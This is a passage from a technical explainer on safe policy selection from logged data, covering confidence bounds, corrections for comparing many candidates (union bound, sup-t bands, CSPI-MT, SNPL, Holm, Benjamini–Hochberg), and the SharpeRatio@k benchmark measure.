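When rewards are non-negative, a few very large weighted rewards usually make the t bound too cautious. A log with none of them has a low average, and a log with several has a high average but also a large standard error, so the bound is low either way. Penalties reverse the skew. Suppose a harmful action has a reward of −2, and every other action has a reward of 1 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy takes the harmful action in 0.1% of cases and the candidate takes it in 10%. The candidate's true value is 0.9 × 2/3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.40, below a threshold of 0.50.

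In 37% of logs with 1,000 records, the harmful action never occurs. The estimate is then about 0.60 and the t bound about 0.58, so the candidate passes. The real risk of a violation is therefore 37% instead of 5%, and it can't be detected from the log.

Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 before weighting them solves this problem. The harmful action then earns 0, the candidate's true value becomes 0.80 and the threshold becomes 0.83. When the harmful action is missing from the log, a tenth of the candidate's decisions count as zero, so the estimate is still about 0.80 and the candidate fails.

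**Unknown behaviour probabilities.** If nobody recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities, analysts have to estimate them, and any error carries over into the weights. Suppose the behaviour policy shows playlist B with probability 0.10, but the analysts estimate 0.08. Each showing of B then counts 11.25 times instead of 9 for the candidate that shows B 90% of the time, and the candidate's estimated value rises from 0.48 to 0.59. Collecting more visits only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Errors multiply over a sequence of steps, so weights that are 10% too high at each of 20 steps give a product nearly seven times too large.

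Mandyam and colleagues measured the effect in an inventory simulation with 20 steps and 11 actions. The behaviour policy chose each action with probability 1/11. They raised the assumed probability of five actions and lowered that of five others by the same amount.

| Error in each probability | Intervals containing the true value (DR-PPI) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.005 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 82% |
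| 0.03 | 72% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. Some misses may not lead to a violation, because the interval lies entirely below the true value. But analysts can't easily rule out errors of 0.02 or 0.03 when they infer a doctor's treatment probabilities from records.

**Hidden confounding.** The log may omit something that influenced both the decision and its outcome. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, but the log doesn't record which. Doctors give drug B to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones, and drug A to the rest.

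| Patients | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 70% |
| Severe | 30% | 20% |

Drug B is worse for everyone. A policy that always gives B would have a value of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the doctors. But 65% of the logged patients who took B recovered, because most of them were mildly ill. Without data on severity, the analysts see that half of all patients got each drug, give each B patient a weight of 2 and estimate the policy's value at 0.65. With 10,000 records, even Hoeffding's lower bound is about 0.63, which is above the doctors' 0.50, so the worse policy passes almost every time.

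The operator cannot detect the problem from this log alone. They also need to know how the doctors made their decisions, or to have data in which treatments were assigned at random. The risk is lower when the behaviour policy is a computer program and the log contains everything the program used.

Validation on hospital records can miss this problem too. In one experiment by Mandyam and colleagues, the behaviour data came from patients who received low doses of potassium, and the "true" value was the average outcome of patients who received high doses. If the two groups differed in ways the records don't show, the high-dose patients' average outcome is not what the high-dose policy would achieve for everyone.

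The bounds describe the period in which the log was collected, so they may not hold if conditions drift. With 10,000 records, the example's empirical Bernstein bound clears the threshold by only 0.014. If the candidate's value falls by 0.02 before deployment and the threshold stays at 0.50, the bound no longer guarantees that the candidate meets the threshold. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes, and say that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason.

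**Tuning on the test data.** Comparing several policies on the same test data can also raise the risk of deploying a bad one above δ, to as much as 2δ with two policies. The risk rises too if analysts change the reward model, the cap or the cleaning rules after a candidate fails.

Choosing a bound after seeing the results has a similar effect. In the example with 10,000 records, the candidate fails under Hoeffding's bound and passes under the t bound. An operator who tries bounds until the candidate passes will nearly always rely on the least cautious one, so its assumptions are the ones that need to hold. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever of two valid intervals is narrower. If each interval can miss the true value 5% of the time, the chosen one can miss it up to 10% of the time unless the analysts correct for the choice.

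Repeating the test as new data arrive also increases the risk. The 2015 policy-improvement paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, so the limit for ten rounds at δ = 5% is 50%. The version of the algorithm in the experiments also reused test data from earlier rounds, although those data had already influenced later candidates. The researchers expected the resulting error to be small compared with the conservatism of the clipped bound.

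If the candidate stays the same and only the log grows, the operator can use a confidence sequence, a series of lower bounds that are all below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses such sequences for one-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can check the bound every day and deploy the candidate as soon as it passes, while keeping the total risk within δ.

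## How can the risk be controlled when many candidates are compared?

A 95% lower bound fails for any one policy at most 5% of the time. If an operator computes such bounds for many candidates and deploys one that passes, the risk can be far higher. Suppose 24 candidates are all just below the threshold, their estimates have independent errors, and each test accepts a bad policy exactly 5% of the time. The probability that at least one passes is

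1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71,

so the operator deploys a bad policy on 71% of logs. Each bound is still valid on its own, but with 24 of them one failure is likely.

All the corrections for comparing many candidates make good policies harder to recognise. In the previous section's example, with 10,000 records and δ = 5%, the candidate with an estimated value of 0.55 had an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.514, so it would pass the threshold of 0.50 if it were the only candidate.

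### Dividing δ among the candidates

The simplest correction tests each of m candidates at δ/m instead of δ. It relies on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(any bad candidate passes) ≤ m × δ/m = δ.

This holds however the errors are related, and the operator may choose among the passing candidates in any way. Statisticians call it the Bonferroni correction. The Bernstein bound becomes

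L = Ĵ − √( 2s² ln(2m/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2m/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

With 24 candidates, L falls to 0.497 and the candidate fails. It would pass in a pool of 13, or in a pool of 24 with about 11,000 records. The correction grows slowly because m appears only inside a logarithm.

The number m has to include every candidate whose estimate could have influenced the choice. If a team looks at 24 estimates and drops the 21 lowest, it still has to divide δ by 24, not by three.

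The shares of δ need not be equal, as long as the operator fixes them before seeing the estimates. An operator with a strong favourite could give it 2.5% and split the remaining 2.5% among the other 23 candidates. The favourite's bound would then be 0.510, which is enough to pass.

### Choosing on one part of the log and testing on another

Data splitting avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The operator splits the records at random, uses one part to choose a single candidate, and computes that candidate's bound from the other part. Because the second part was not used to make the choice, the candidate can be treated as fixed in advance, and the full δ applies to its bound.

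The next table compares several ways of handling 24 candidates, assuming that the estimate is still 0.55 and the variance is still 1 in the test records.

| Procedure | Records in the test | δ per tested policy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no correction needed | 10,000 | 5% | 0.514 |
| Test all 24 | 10,000 | 0.21% | 0.497 |
| Choose on half, test on half | 5,000 | 5% | 0.494 |
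| Choose on a fifth, test on the rest | 8,000 | 5% | 0.509 |
| Shortlist three on a fifth, test on the rest | 8,000 | 1.67% | 0.501 |

Splitting the log equally between selection and testing does slightly worse than the union bound here, while keeping four fifths of it for the test lets the candidate pass. However, a smaller selection set leads to more wrong choices. Suppose the best candidate has a true value of 0.55, a rival has 0.52 and their errors are independent. The rival gets the higher estimate about 7% of the time with 5,000 records for choosing, and 17% of the time with 2,000. The test still protects users from a bad policy, but the operator will more often test a mediocre one and end up keeping the current policy.

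One compromise is to shortlist a few candidates. Another is to take the later test into account when choosing a policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, 2025) describes a method that weighs a policy's estimated gain against its chance of passing a significance test on the held-out data. Under this method, a policy with a modest but precisely estimated gain can be a better choice than one with a large, uncertain gain.

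Analysts can also try to correct the winner's estimate for selection bias without holding out data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that in experiments comparing a current treatment with challengers, this correction may add so much variance that the operator can no longer tell with confidence whether the winner is worth deploying.

### Simultaneous bands and CSPI-MT

The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two candidates ever pass by mistake on the same log. When candidates share errors, their mistakes tend to coincide and the correction can be smaller. Simultaneous confidence bands use this overlap. The version called the sup-t band works as follows:

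1. Estimate the variances and covariances of the candidates' estimates from the log.
2. Simulate many sets of normally distributed errors with those covariances, for example 10,000 sets.
3. In each set, divide every error by its standard error and record the largest result.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these largest results, z*, and give every candidate the lower bound Ĵ − z* × s/√n.

In the running example, s/√n is 0.01. An uncorrected normal bound uses a multiplier of 1.645 and gives 0.534. For 24 candidates, the union bound divides δ by 24, which raises the multiplier to 2.87 and lowers the bound to 0.521. If all pairs of errors have a correlation of 0.9, the sup-t multiplier is only about 2.20 and the bound is 0.528. If the errors are independent, the sup-t multiplier is almost the same as the union bound's.

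The candidate passes in all these cases because normal bounds are less conservative. But testing many candidates relies on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is usually least accurate.

*CSPI-MT* combines data splitting with sup-t bands for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at least some cutoff. The baseline might treat everyone or no one. A candidate policy differs from the baseline only for people whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, so the method uses a doubly robust estimator to estimate the gain from those people alone.

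The method uses 20% of the records to build a shortlist of cutoffs. For each cutoff, it estimates the gain and the probability of passing the later test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then considers those with larger estimated gains, in order of how strongly their errors correlate with the first cutoff's. It adds a cutoff only if every cutoff on the list would still be expected to pass after the wider correction. It then uses the other 80% of the records to compute sup-t bounds on the gains. If several cutoffs pass, the method returns the one with the highest estimated gain in the full data. If none passes, it keeps the baseline.

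A simpler version, CSPI, tests only one cutoff. It picks the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and probability of passing.

One simulation was designed to provoke violations. Treatment lowered the outcome by 0.25 on average at every score, so the baseline of treating no one was the best policy. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without a test, gave a policy worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and the 2015 policy-improvement algorithm by Thomas and colleagues all stayed below the tolerated level, for levels between 1% and 20%. There were 500 simulations per level. (The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text and 2,000 in a caption.)

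Other experiments measured how often the methods found an improvement when one existed. With a tolerated risk of 5%, both new methods passed a policy more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm in two simulations. They passed one about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job-search counselling, where each candidate policy used an age cutoff. The 2015 algorithm's Hoeffding version never found an improvement, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline.

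Much of the gain over the 2015 algorithm probably comes from the doubly robust estimator, since CSPI achieved that much while testing only one cutoff. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only loosely related to the treatment's effect, which made a cutoff chosen from a fifth of the data unreliable.

### SNPL: choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting works poorly when effects are tiny compared with the noise, because the candidate that looks best in one part of the log often looks mediocre in the other, and dividing δ works poorly when there are thousands of candidates. *SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning) addresses both problems by using the whole log twice and adding random noise to the selection.

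The operator names one goal outcome to maximise and one or more guardrail outcomes, each with an allowed loss relative to the baseline. A policy is safe only if it meets all the guardrails. The method has four steps:

1. For each candidate, compute a lower bound on its margin over each guardrail's limit, and keep the smallest as the candidate's score.
2. Add random noise to each score and to the passing mark of zero. Shortlist candidates whose noisy score exceeds the noisy mark, and stop at a preset maximum, such as ten.
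3. Recompute joint bounds for the shortlisted candidates from the same records, without noise but at a stricter error level.
4. Among the candidates whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal value. If there is none, return the baseline.

The noise makes the selection stable. A selection method is ε-stable if changing one record changes the probability of any shortlist by a factor of at most e^ε. The definition comes from differential privacy, which uses it to limit how much a published result can reveal about one person. Here, stability limits how closely the shortlist can follow accidental errors in the log. When ε is small, the bounds need only a small correction for using the same records as the selection.

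If the tolerated risk is δ, the bounds in step 3 must use

δ′ = (δ − β) exp( −nε²/2 − ε √( n ln(2/β) / 2 ) ),

where β is any number between 0 and δ. The experiments used δ = 10% and ε = 0.1/√n, for which the best β gives δ′ = 8.1%. In return, the correction covers only the shortlist. With 2,949 candidates and two guardrails, the union bound has to cover 5,898 comparisons. SNPL with a shortlist of ten has to cover 20. For the finite-sample bounds in the paper, this saves about as much as nearly doubling the log would.

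The main experiment used a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. A policy decided which of two treatments each user received. The goal was to raise user retention without increasing message costs by more than 50%. Retention was also a guardrail, so it was not allowed to fall. The researchers used most of the 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 candidate policies, which left about 13,000 records for selection and testing. They resampled those remaining records to create 300 logs of each size.

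With 12,000 records and bounds valid for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for data splitting and the union bound. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, it found a policy about 50% more often than the best alternative.

Neither SNPL nor the union bound returned a policy that broke a guardrail in any of these runs. Data splitting did when it used approximate bounds and small logs. In the worst case, the logs had at most 500 records, three quarters of which were used to choose a policy, and 44% of the policies returned were unsafe. A normal approximation based on the remaining 125 or fewer records is apparently not reliable enough for this task.

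SNPL loses its advantage when good policies are easier to recognise. In a synthetic test with 1,000 records and much stronger effects, these were the shares of runs in which each method returned a new policy:

| Candidates | SNPL | Union bound | Splitting, a quarter for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% |
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% |

None of the methods returned an unsafe policy. The union bound can consider every candidate, while SNPL can consider only a short, partly random list. SNPL therefore looks most useful for large pools with weak effects. With a few dozen candidates, the union bound or a sup-t band is simpler and will often find more improvements.

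### Ranking by the lower bound

All these methods determine which candidates pass. Operators can also rank candidates by their lower bounds instead of their estimates, which researchers call pessimism. If one candidate has an estimate of 0.60 and a lower bound of 0.48, and another has an estimate of 0.55 and a lower bound of 0.51, the pessimistic choice is the second. This helps because noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high.

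Pessimistic ranking alone doesn't guarantee that the winner reaches the threshold, since one candidate always has the highest bound. If the behaviour policy π_b is in the pool and all the bounds hold, the winner π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π_b).

The winner can therefore be worse than the behaviour policy, but by at most the gap between the behaviour policy's true value and its lower bound. This gap is usually small because the behaviour policy's weights all equal 1. With four candidates, 10,000 records, rewards of 0 or 1 and a behaviour policy that earns 0.50, the Bernstein gap is about 0.017. Ruling out this loss requires the winner's lower bound to reach the threshold, with δ divided among the candidates.

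Kuzborskij and colleagues tested pessimistic ranking on eight classification datasets, where choosing the right label earned a reward of 1. The behaviour policy systematically chose wrong labels in two classes. The three candidates were a near-perfect policy and two policies trained from the log. Ranking by their self-normalised bound gave average rewards of 0.90 to 0.91 on every dataset, while ranking by doubly robust estimates gave between 0.21 and 0.91.

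A bound has to be reliable as well as tight. An approximate bound based on empirical likelihood was very close to the true value on average, but it varied a lot and was too high more often than intended at strict confidence levels. Ranking policies by this bound gave average rewards of only 0.21 to 0.71. A bound based on Chebyshev's inequality was so loose that it selected no policy on seven of the eight datasets.

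These results are averages over ten trials per dataset. Kuzborskij and colleagues did not report how often the chosen policy was worse than the behaviour policy.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, did count violations. Their estimator reduces large weighted rewards gradually instead of cutting them off at a cap:

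Ĵ_LS = mean[ ln(1 + λwr) / λ ].

With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 1 hardly changes, one of 10 counts as 9.5 and one of 500 counts as 179. For non-negative rewards, a valid lower bound for m candidates is

L = Ĵ_LS − ln(m/δ) / (λn).

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the bound and the smoothed estimate give the same ranking. The bound is also tighter than the Bernstein bound in the running example. With 24 candidates and the paper's recommended λ for selection, about 0.037, the bound is at least 0.509. The candidate that failed under the Bernstein bound passes on the same data with the same protection.

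The selection experiment used 11 classification datasets with ten random repetitions each, for a total of 110 runs. The behaviour policy was faulty, and a fifth of the rewards were wrong. The four candidates were the behaviour policy itself, a near-perfect policy and two policies trained from the log. Records kept out of training and selection provided the true values. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome.

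| Ranking by | Worse than the behaviour policy | Best candidate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 11 | 75 | 24 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Logarithmic smoothing bound | 0 | 86 | 24 |
| Implicit exploration bound | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Clipped, second-moment bound | 0 | 35 | 75 |
| Clipped, empirical Bernstein bound | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound | 0 | 0 | 110 |

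Implicit exploration adds a small constant to the behaviour policy's probabilities, which shrinks the weights. The "neither" column must include runs that kept the behaviour policy, since the paper has no separate category for them.

The two ordinary estimates led to violations in 9% to 10% of runs, and the five bounds led to none. All the violations were on the seven of the eleven datasets that had fewer than 1,500 records. On those seven, importance sampling led to violations in 11 of 70 runs.

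The bounds differed greatly in how often they selected the best policy. Logarithmic smoothing selected it as often as the self-normalised estimate did. The bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues never selected it, although the bound had performed best in their own experiment. Its proof doesn't cover noisy rewards, and it was often too loose to be informative on the smaller datasets in a related test by Sakhi and colleagues.

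Zero violations in 110 runs gives a 95% upper limit of 2.7% on the average violation rate across these datasets. The pool always contained a near-perfect policy, which made the choice easier than it would be if every new candidate were slightly worse than the current policy.

### Testing several policies at once

An operator who sends k policies to a live test can limit either the expected share of bad ones or the chance that the set contains any. Let pᵢ be the probability, given the log, that selected policy i is below the threshold. Then

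expected rate@k = (p₁ + … + p_k) / k,

max pᵢ ≤ P(any violation) ≤ p₁ + … + p_k.

The chance of at least one violation depends on how the policies' errors are related, but the expected violation rate does not. Suppose four selected policies have violation probabilities of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. The expected rate@4 is their average, 5%. The chance of at least one violation is 8% if the violations overlap as much as possible, 18.6% if they are independent and 20% if no two occur together. With ten policies at 5% each, the expected rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 50%.

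These formulas need calibrated probabilities, so about 10% of the policies given a 10% probability of being bad should turn out to be bad. This must also hold among the selected policies. With a realistic prior it does, because the probability already takes the whole log into account. With a flat prior the probabilities can be far off. Suppose 24 candidates all have a true value of 0.48, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.032. The highest estimate averages 0.54, and at that estimate a flat prior gives the winner only a 9% chance of being below 0.50, even though its true value is 0.48. Operators can check calibration by comparing the probabilities given to policies they selected in the past with the results of the live tests.

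Without such probabilities, operators can use tests. A candidate's p-value is the smallest δ at which it would pass. The next table shows the five lowest p-values among 24 candidates and the limits under three procedures at δ = 5%. The other 19 p-values are all above 5%.

| Candidate | p-value | Union bound | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.208% | 0.208% | 0.208% |
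| 2 | 0.213% | 0.208% | 0.217% | 0.417% |
| 3 | 0.600% | 0.208% | 0.227% | 0.625% |
| 4 | 0.800% | 0.208% | 0.238% | 0.833% |
| 5 | 3.000% | 0.208% | 0.250% | 1.042% |

The union bound accepts only candidate 1. Holm's method tests the candidates in order at δ/24, δ/23 and so on, stops at the first failure, and accepts two candidates. Both methods keep the chance of any violation at or below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the candidates from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most i × δ/24, and accepts every candidate up to that rank. Here it accepts four. It limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted, counting the share as zero when it accepts none. The guarantee holds for independent errors and for some kinds of positive correlation. With 24 candidates, the operator would have to divide δ by about 3.8 to cover any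 correlation.

Holm's method is a step-down test. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses step-down testing to choose among language-model policies by their weakest responses. It certifies better policies than testing every proposal at δ/24 does, but its guarantees hold no more often in practice.

SNPL's bounds hold for all shortlisted policies at once, so an operator could deploy every policy that passes and still keep the chance of any violation at or below δ. The same is true of the union bound and sup-t bands. If the operator splits the data and tests only one policy, the guarantee covers only that policy.

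When the selection is large, the operator can test the share of bad choices directly. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (Bi, Pinilla and Zhu, 2026) examined a rule that selected 595 of 11,265 compounds for extra measurements. With missing outcomes counted as bad, 206 of the selections (34.6%) were unnecessary. This was just below the preset limit of 35%, but the 95% upper bound was 38.0%, so the rule did not replace the laboratory's fixed plan. With only four policies, the observed share is far too coarse for such a test, and the operator has to rely on each policy's probability or p-value.

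The chance of any violation is the right thing to limit when a single bad policy could do serious or irreversible harm, as in medical treatment. In the example with probabilities of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, a 5% limit would allow only the first policy, because adding the second could raise the chance of any violation to 6%.

The expected rate suits short, closely monitored tests in which a bad policy loses a little revenue or listening time. The same 5% limit would then allow all four policies. If each policy gets an equal share of the test users, the expected rate is also the expected share of users who get a bad policy. If the groups are unequal, the operator should weight each policy's violation probability by the size of its group. When only one policy goes live, the expected rate equals the chance of any violation.

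## How much return is given up to avoid violations?

An operator who always keeps the behaviour policy never commits a violation but also never improves the return. Most ways of lowering the risk of a violation also give up some potential improvement. A stricter δ, a higher threshold and a smaller top-k set all reject some good policies along with bad ones. How much return is lost depends largely on how noisy the estimates are.

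### The price of a stricter test

Suppose the behaviour policy's value is 10, and an operator assesses many candidates one at a time. Half have a true value of 12 and the other half 9. The error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 1. The operator deploys a candidate only if its lower bound is at least 10, and otherwise keeps the behaviour policy, which counts as a gain of zero.

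| δ | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted | Violations per 1,000 candidates | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 16% | 79 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 88% | 3.3% | 16 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.4% | 2 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.04% | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Always keep the behaviour policy | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A perfect test would accept every good candidate and no bad ones, for an average gain of 1. With δ at 50%, the lower bound equals the estimate. Tightening δ from 50% to 20% prevents four fifths of the violations and loses only 4% of the gain. Tightening it from 5% to 1% prevents only about two violations per 1,000 candidates but loses 42% of the gain.

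With a larger log, less return is given up to avoid violations. With four times as many records, the standard error is 0.5, and the average gain at δ = 1% rises from 0.37 to 0.95.

Raising the threshold in the test works much like tightening δ. If the operator keeps δ at 5% but requires the lower bound to reach 11, only 26% of the good candidates pass, the same as with a threshold of 10 and δ at 0.4%. The two settings differ when some estimates are noisier than others, because a stricter δ raises the estimate needed to pass more for noisier candidates, while a higher threshold raises it equally for all.

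### Return and violations as k grows

When several policies go into a live test, the usual measure of return is best@k, the highest true value in the top-k set:

best@k = max J(π), over the policies π in the top-k set.

This is the value the operator gets if the live test correctly identifies the best tested policy. For a given pool, it equals the highest value in the pool minus regret@k. Unlike regret, it requires only the values of the tested policies.

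The next table uses the same ten candidates, A to J. The threshold and the behaviour policy's value are both 10. The estimator is less accurate than the one in the earlier example and ranks C first instead of A.

| k | Policy added | True value | best@k | Bad policies in the set | Rate@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | G | 8 | 13 | 1 | 0.33 |
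| 4 | E | 9.5 | 13 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | A | 14 | 14 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | D | 11 | 14 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | F | 9 | 14 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | H | 7 | 14 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | I | 6 | 14 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | J | 4 | 14 | 6 | 0.60 |

A plot of the trade-off has rate@k on the horizontal axis and best@k on the vertical axis, with one point for each k. The point for keeping the behaviour policy is at a rate of 0 and a return of 10. Points higher and further left are better. Only k = 2 and k = 6 are worth considering in this example, since for every other k one of these two is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Going from two policies to six raises the final value from 13 to 14, but some users then get G or E during the test.

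Adding D lowers the rate from 0.40 to 0.33, although G and E are still in the test. Whether this helps users depends on how the operator assigns them to policies. If a fixed number of test users is split among the policies, fewer of them get G or E when D is added. If each policy gets 1% of all users, as in Spotify's playlist test, adding D doesn't change how many users get G or E. In that case, the number of bad policies is the better choice for the horizontal axis, and k = 6 has no advantage over k = 5.

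A curve from one log is jagged, so it is better to average over many logs. SCOPE-RL's top-k function returns both best@k and the violation rate, which are enough to draw the plot. To draw a curve over δ, the analyst repeats the selection at several values. SCOPE-RL can rank candidates by any of the four lower bounds described earlier, but the analyst still has to remove those whose bound falls below the threshold.

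All of this requires the policies' true values, so an operator with a new log can't plot the real curve before the live test. The operator can instead sample many plausible sets of policy values, as BayesDICE does, and average best@k and rate@k over the samples. The samples should include the errors that candidates share, because treating positively correlated errors as independent usually makes the expected best@k too high.

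The number of live tests an operator can run also affects which learning method is best. Kiyohara and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov in which the preferred algorithm changed with the number of policies tested online. That study measured only the expected value of the best policy, so it left out users' losses during the tests.

### SharpeRatio@k

The 2023 benchmark paper by Kiyohara and colleagues, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, combines return and risk in one score:

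SharpeRatio@k = ( best@k − J(π_b) ) / std@k.

The denominator is the standard deviation of the true values in the top-k set,

std@k = √( (1/k) Σ ( J(π) − mean@k )² ),

where the sum runs over the set and mean@k is its average value. A high score requires a large gain over the behaviour policy, a small spread among the tested policies, or both.

In finance, the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's return above that of a risk-free asset by the standard deviation of its returns. A fund that earns slightly less than another can have a higher ratio if its returns are much steadier. Kiyohara and colleagues apply the ratio to policy selection by treating the top-k set as a portfolio of policies and the behaviour policy as the risk-free asset.

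The analogy to an investment portfolio is loose. An investor earns the average return of everything in the portfolio, and the risk comes from changes over time. An operator tests k policies for a few weeks and keeps only the best one, so some spread among the policies is useful because it makes a very good one more likely.

The paper includes the behaviour policy among the candidates and says the score is therefore never negative. This is true only if the behaviour policy is always one of the k selected policies, whatever its estimated value. Otherwise, all k could be worse than it. SCOPE-RL's documentation repeats the claim, but the reference page for the standard top-k function lists no setting that adds the behaviour policy.

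A 2024 slide presentation by Kiyohara and colleagues adds to the confusion. Its worked example compares two top-3 sets with a baseline of 1.0. The standard deviation in the example leaves out the behaviour policy and fits division by k − 1 instead of k. But the slides' MountainCar results run to k = 11 with only ten candidates, which suggests that the behaviour policy counts as the eleventh. These are the scores under three versions of the calculation:

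| Version | Set 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 | Set 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| Published formula, selected policies only | 1.63 | 2.31 |
| Published formula, behaviour policy added | 1.85 | 2.43 |

The safer set scores better every time, but the scores for the same set differ by up to 39%. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state how they handled the behaviour policy.

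The score also breaks down when the operator tests only one policy. If the set excludes the behaviour policy, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined. Adding the behaviour policy makes every improvement score exactly 2, so with a baseline of 10, a new policy worth 10.1 gets the same score as one worth 20.

### Two illustrations

The paper's first example compares the two estimators mentioned earlier, X, which underestimates near-optimal policies, and Y, which overestimates poor ones. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret@1 of zero. The best policies in their top-3 sets are equally good, so the numerator of SharpeRatio@3 is the same. Y's set also contains poor policies, so its standard deviation is much larger and its score is lower than X's.

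The other illustration compares estimator W, which always underestimates, with estimator Z, which ranks policies at random. The accuracy measures barely distinguish them:

| Measure | W (cautious) | Z (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 60.1 | 58.6 |
| Rank correlation | 0.079 | 0.023 |
| Regret@1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Whether W or Z has the higher SharpeRatio@k depends on the behaviour policy's value. W scores higher when that value is 5, the two are about equal when it is 10, and Z scores higher when it is 15. Kiyohara and colleagues explain that W avoids poor policies, which matters most when the baseline is weak, whereas Z is more likely to find a policy that beats a strong baseline.

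The result for the strong baseline is questionable as advice. Suppose the behaviour policy's value is 15, a cautious estimator selects policies worth 12, 11 and 10, and a random one selects policies worth 17, 8 and 3. With the behaviour policy added to each set, the cautious selection scores 0 and the random one 0.36. The random selection includes a policy 2 points better than the behaviour policy, but its other two are 7 and 12 points worse. The worst policy in the cautious selection is only 5 points worse. An operator who already has a good policy may well prefer to test none of the six.

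### The benchmark

Kiyohara and colleagues also used the score to compare five estimators on seven simulated control tasks. The estimators were the direct method, per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust method, marginalised importance sampling and its doubly robust version. All the weighted estimators were self-normalised.

For each task, the researchers trained policies with two offline learning methods and three neural networks per method. They made four versions of each policy with different levels of randomness, for 24 policies in total. Each trial drew ten of the 24 as candidates and estimated their values from 10,000 logged sequences. Ten random seeds per task gave 70 trials.

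The next table shows in how many of the ten trials per task the best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by an accuracy measure.

| Task | Rank correlation | Mean squared error | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| InvertedPendulum | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| CartPole | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| MountainCar | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 10 | 9 |
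| Total (of 70) | 36 | 42 | 59 |

If one of the five estimators were picked at random for each of two measures, the picks would differ in about 56 of 70 trials. Regret@1 therefore agreed with SharpeRatio@5 about as often as chance would predict. Ties may partly explain this, since several estimators can have zero regret by finding the best policy. Rank correlation agreed with SharpeRatio@5 in nearly half of the trials, probably because an estimator that ranks the whole pool well tends to keep bad policies out of the top five.

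These counts show that the choice of measure matters, but they can't show which measure is right. Kiyohara and colleagues look more closely at individual tasks to judge that.

In MountainCar, the reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Marginalised importance sampling scored best on mean squared error and regret, even though its first four choices included a very poor policy. The direct method scored best on rank correlation and SharpeRatio@7. Per-decision importance sampling scored best on SharpeRatio@4. Its first choices are good, but they are joined by a very poor policy once k, the number of policies tested, exceeds 5. The best estimator therefore depends on k, so it makes sense for the operator to decide on k first.

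Per-decision importance sampling also had a higher rank correlation than the doubly robust marginalised estimator. But the doubly robust estimator kept poor policies out of the test until k reached 8 or 9, which would probably matter more to an operator who can test six or seven policies.

According to SCOPE-RL's documentation, marginalised importance sampling ranked nearly all the policies correctly on the Acrobot task but greatly overestimated one of the worst. The method still scored best on the accuracy measures. The direct method ordered the top candidates poorly and scored badly on accuracy, but it ranked the worst policy last and had the best SharpeRatio@k from k = 6 upwards.

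On Hopper, the direct method and marginalised importance sampling had almost the same std@k, among the lowest of the five estimators. But marginalised importance sampling had the best SharpeRatio@k and the direct method had the worst. The direct method overestimated poor policies, so the policies it selected were all mediocre or bad, which kept their standard deviation low. A low standard deviation alone therefore doesn't show that the selected policies are safe.

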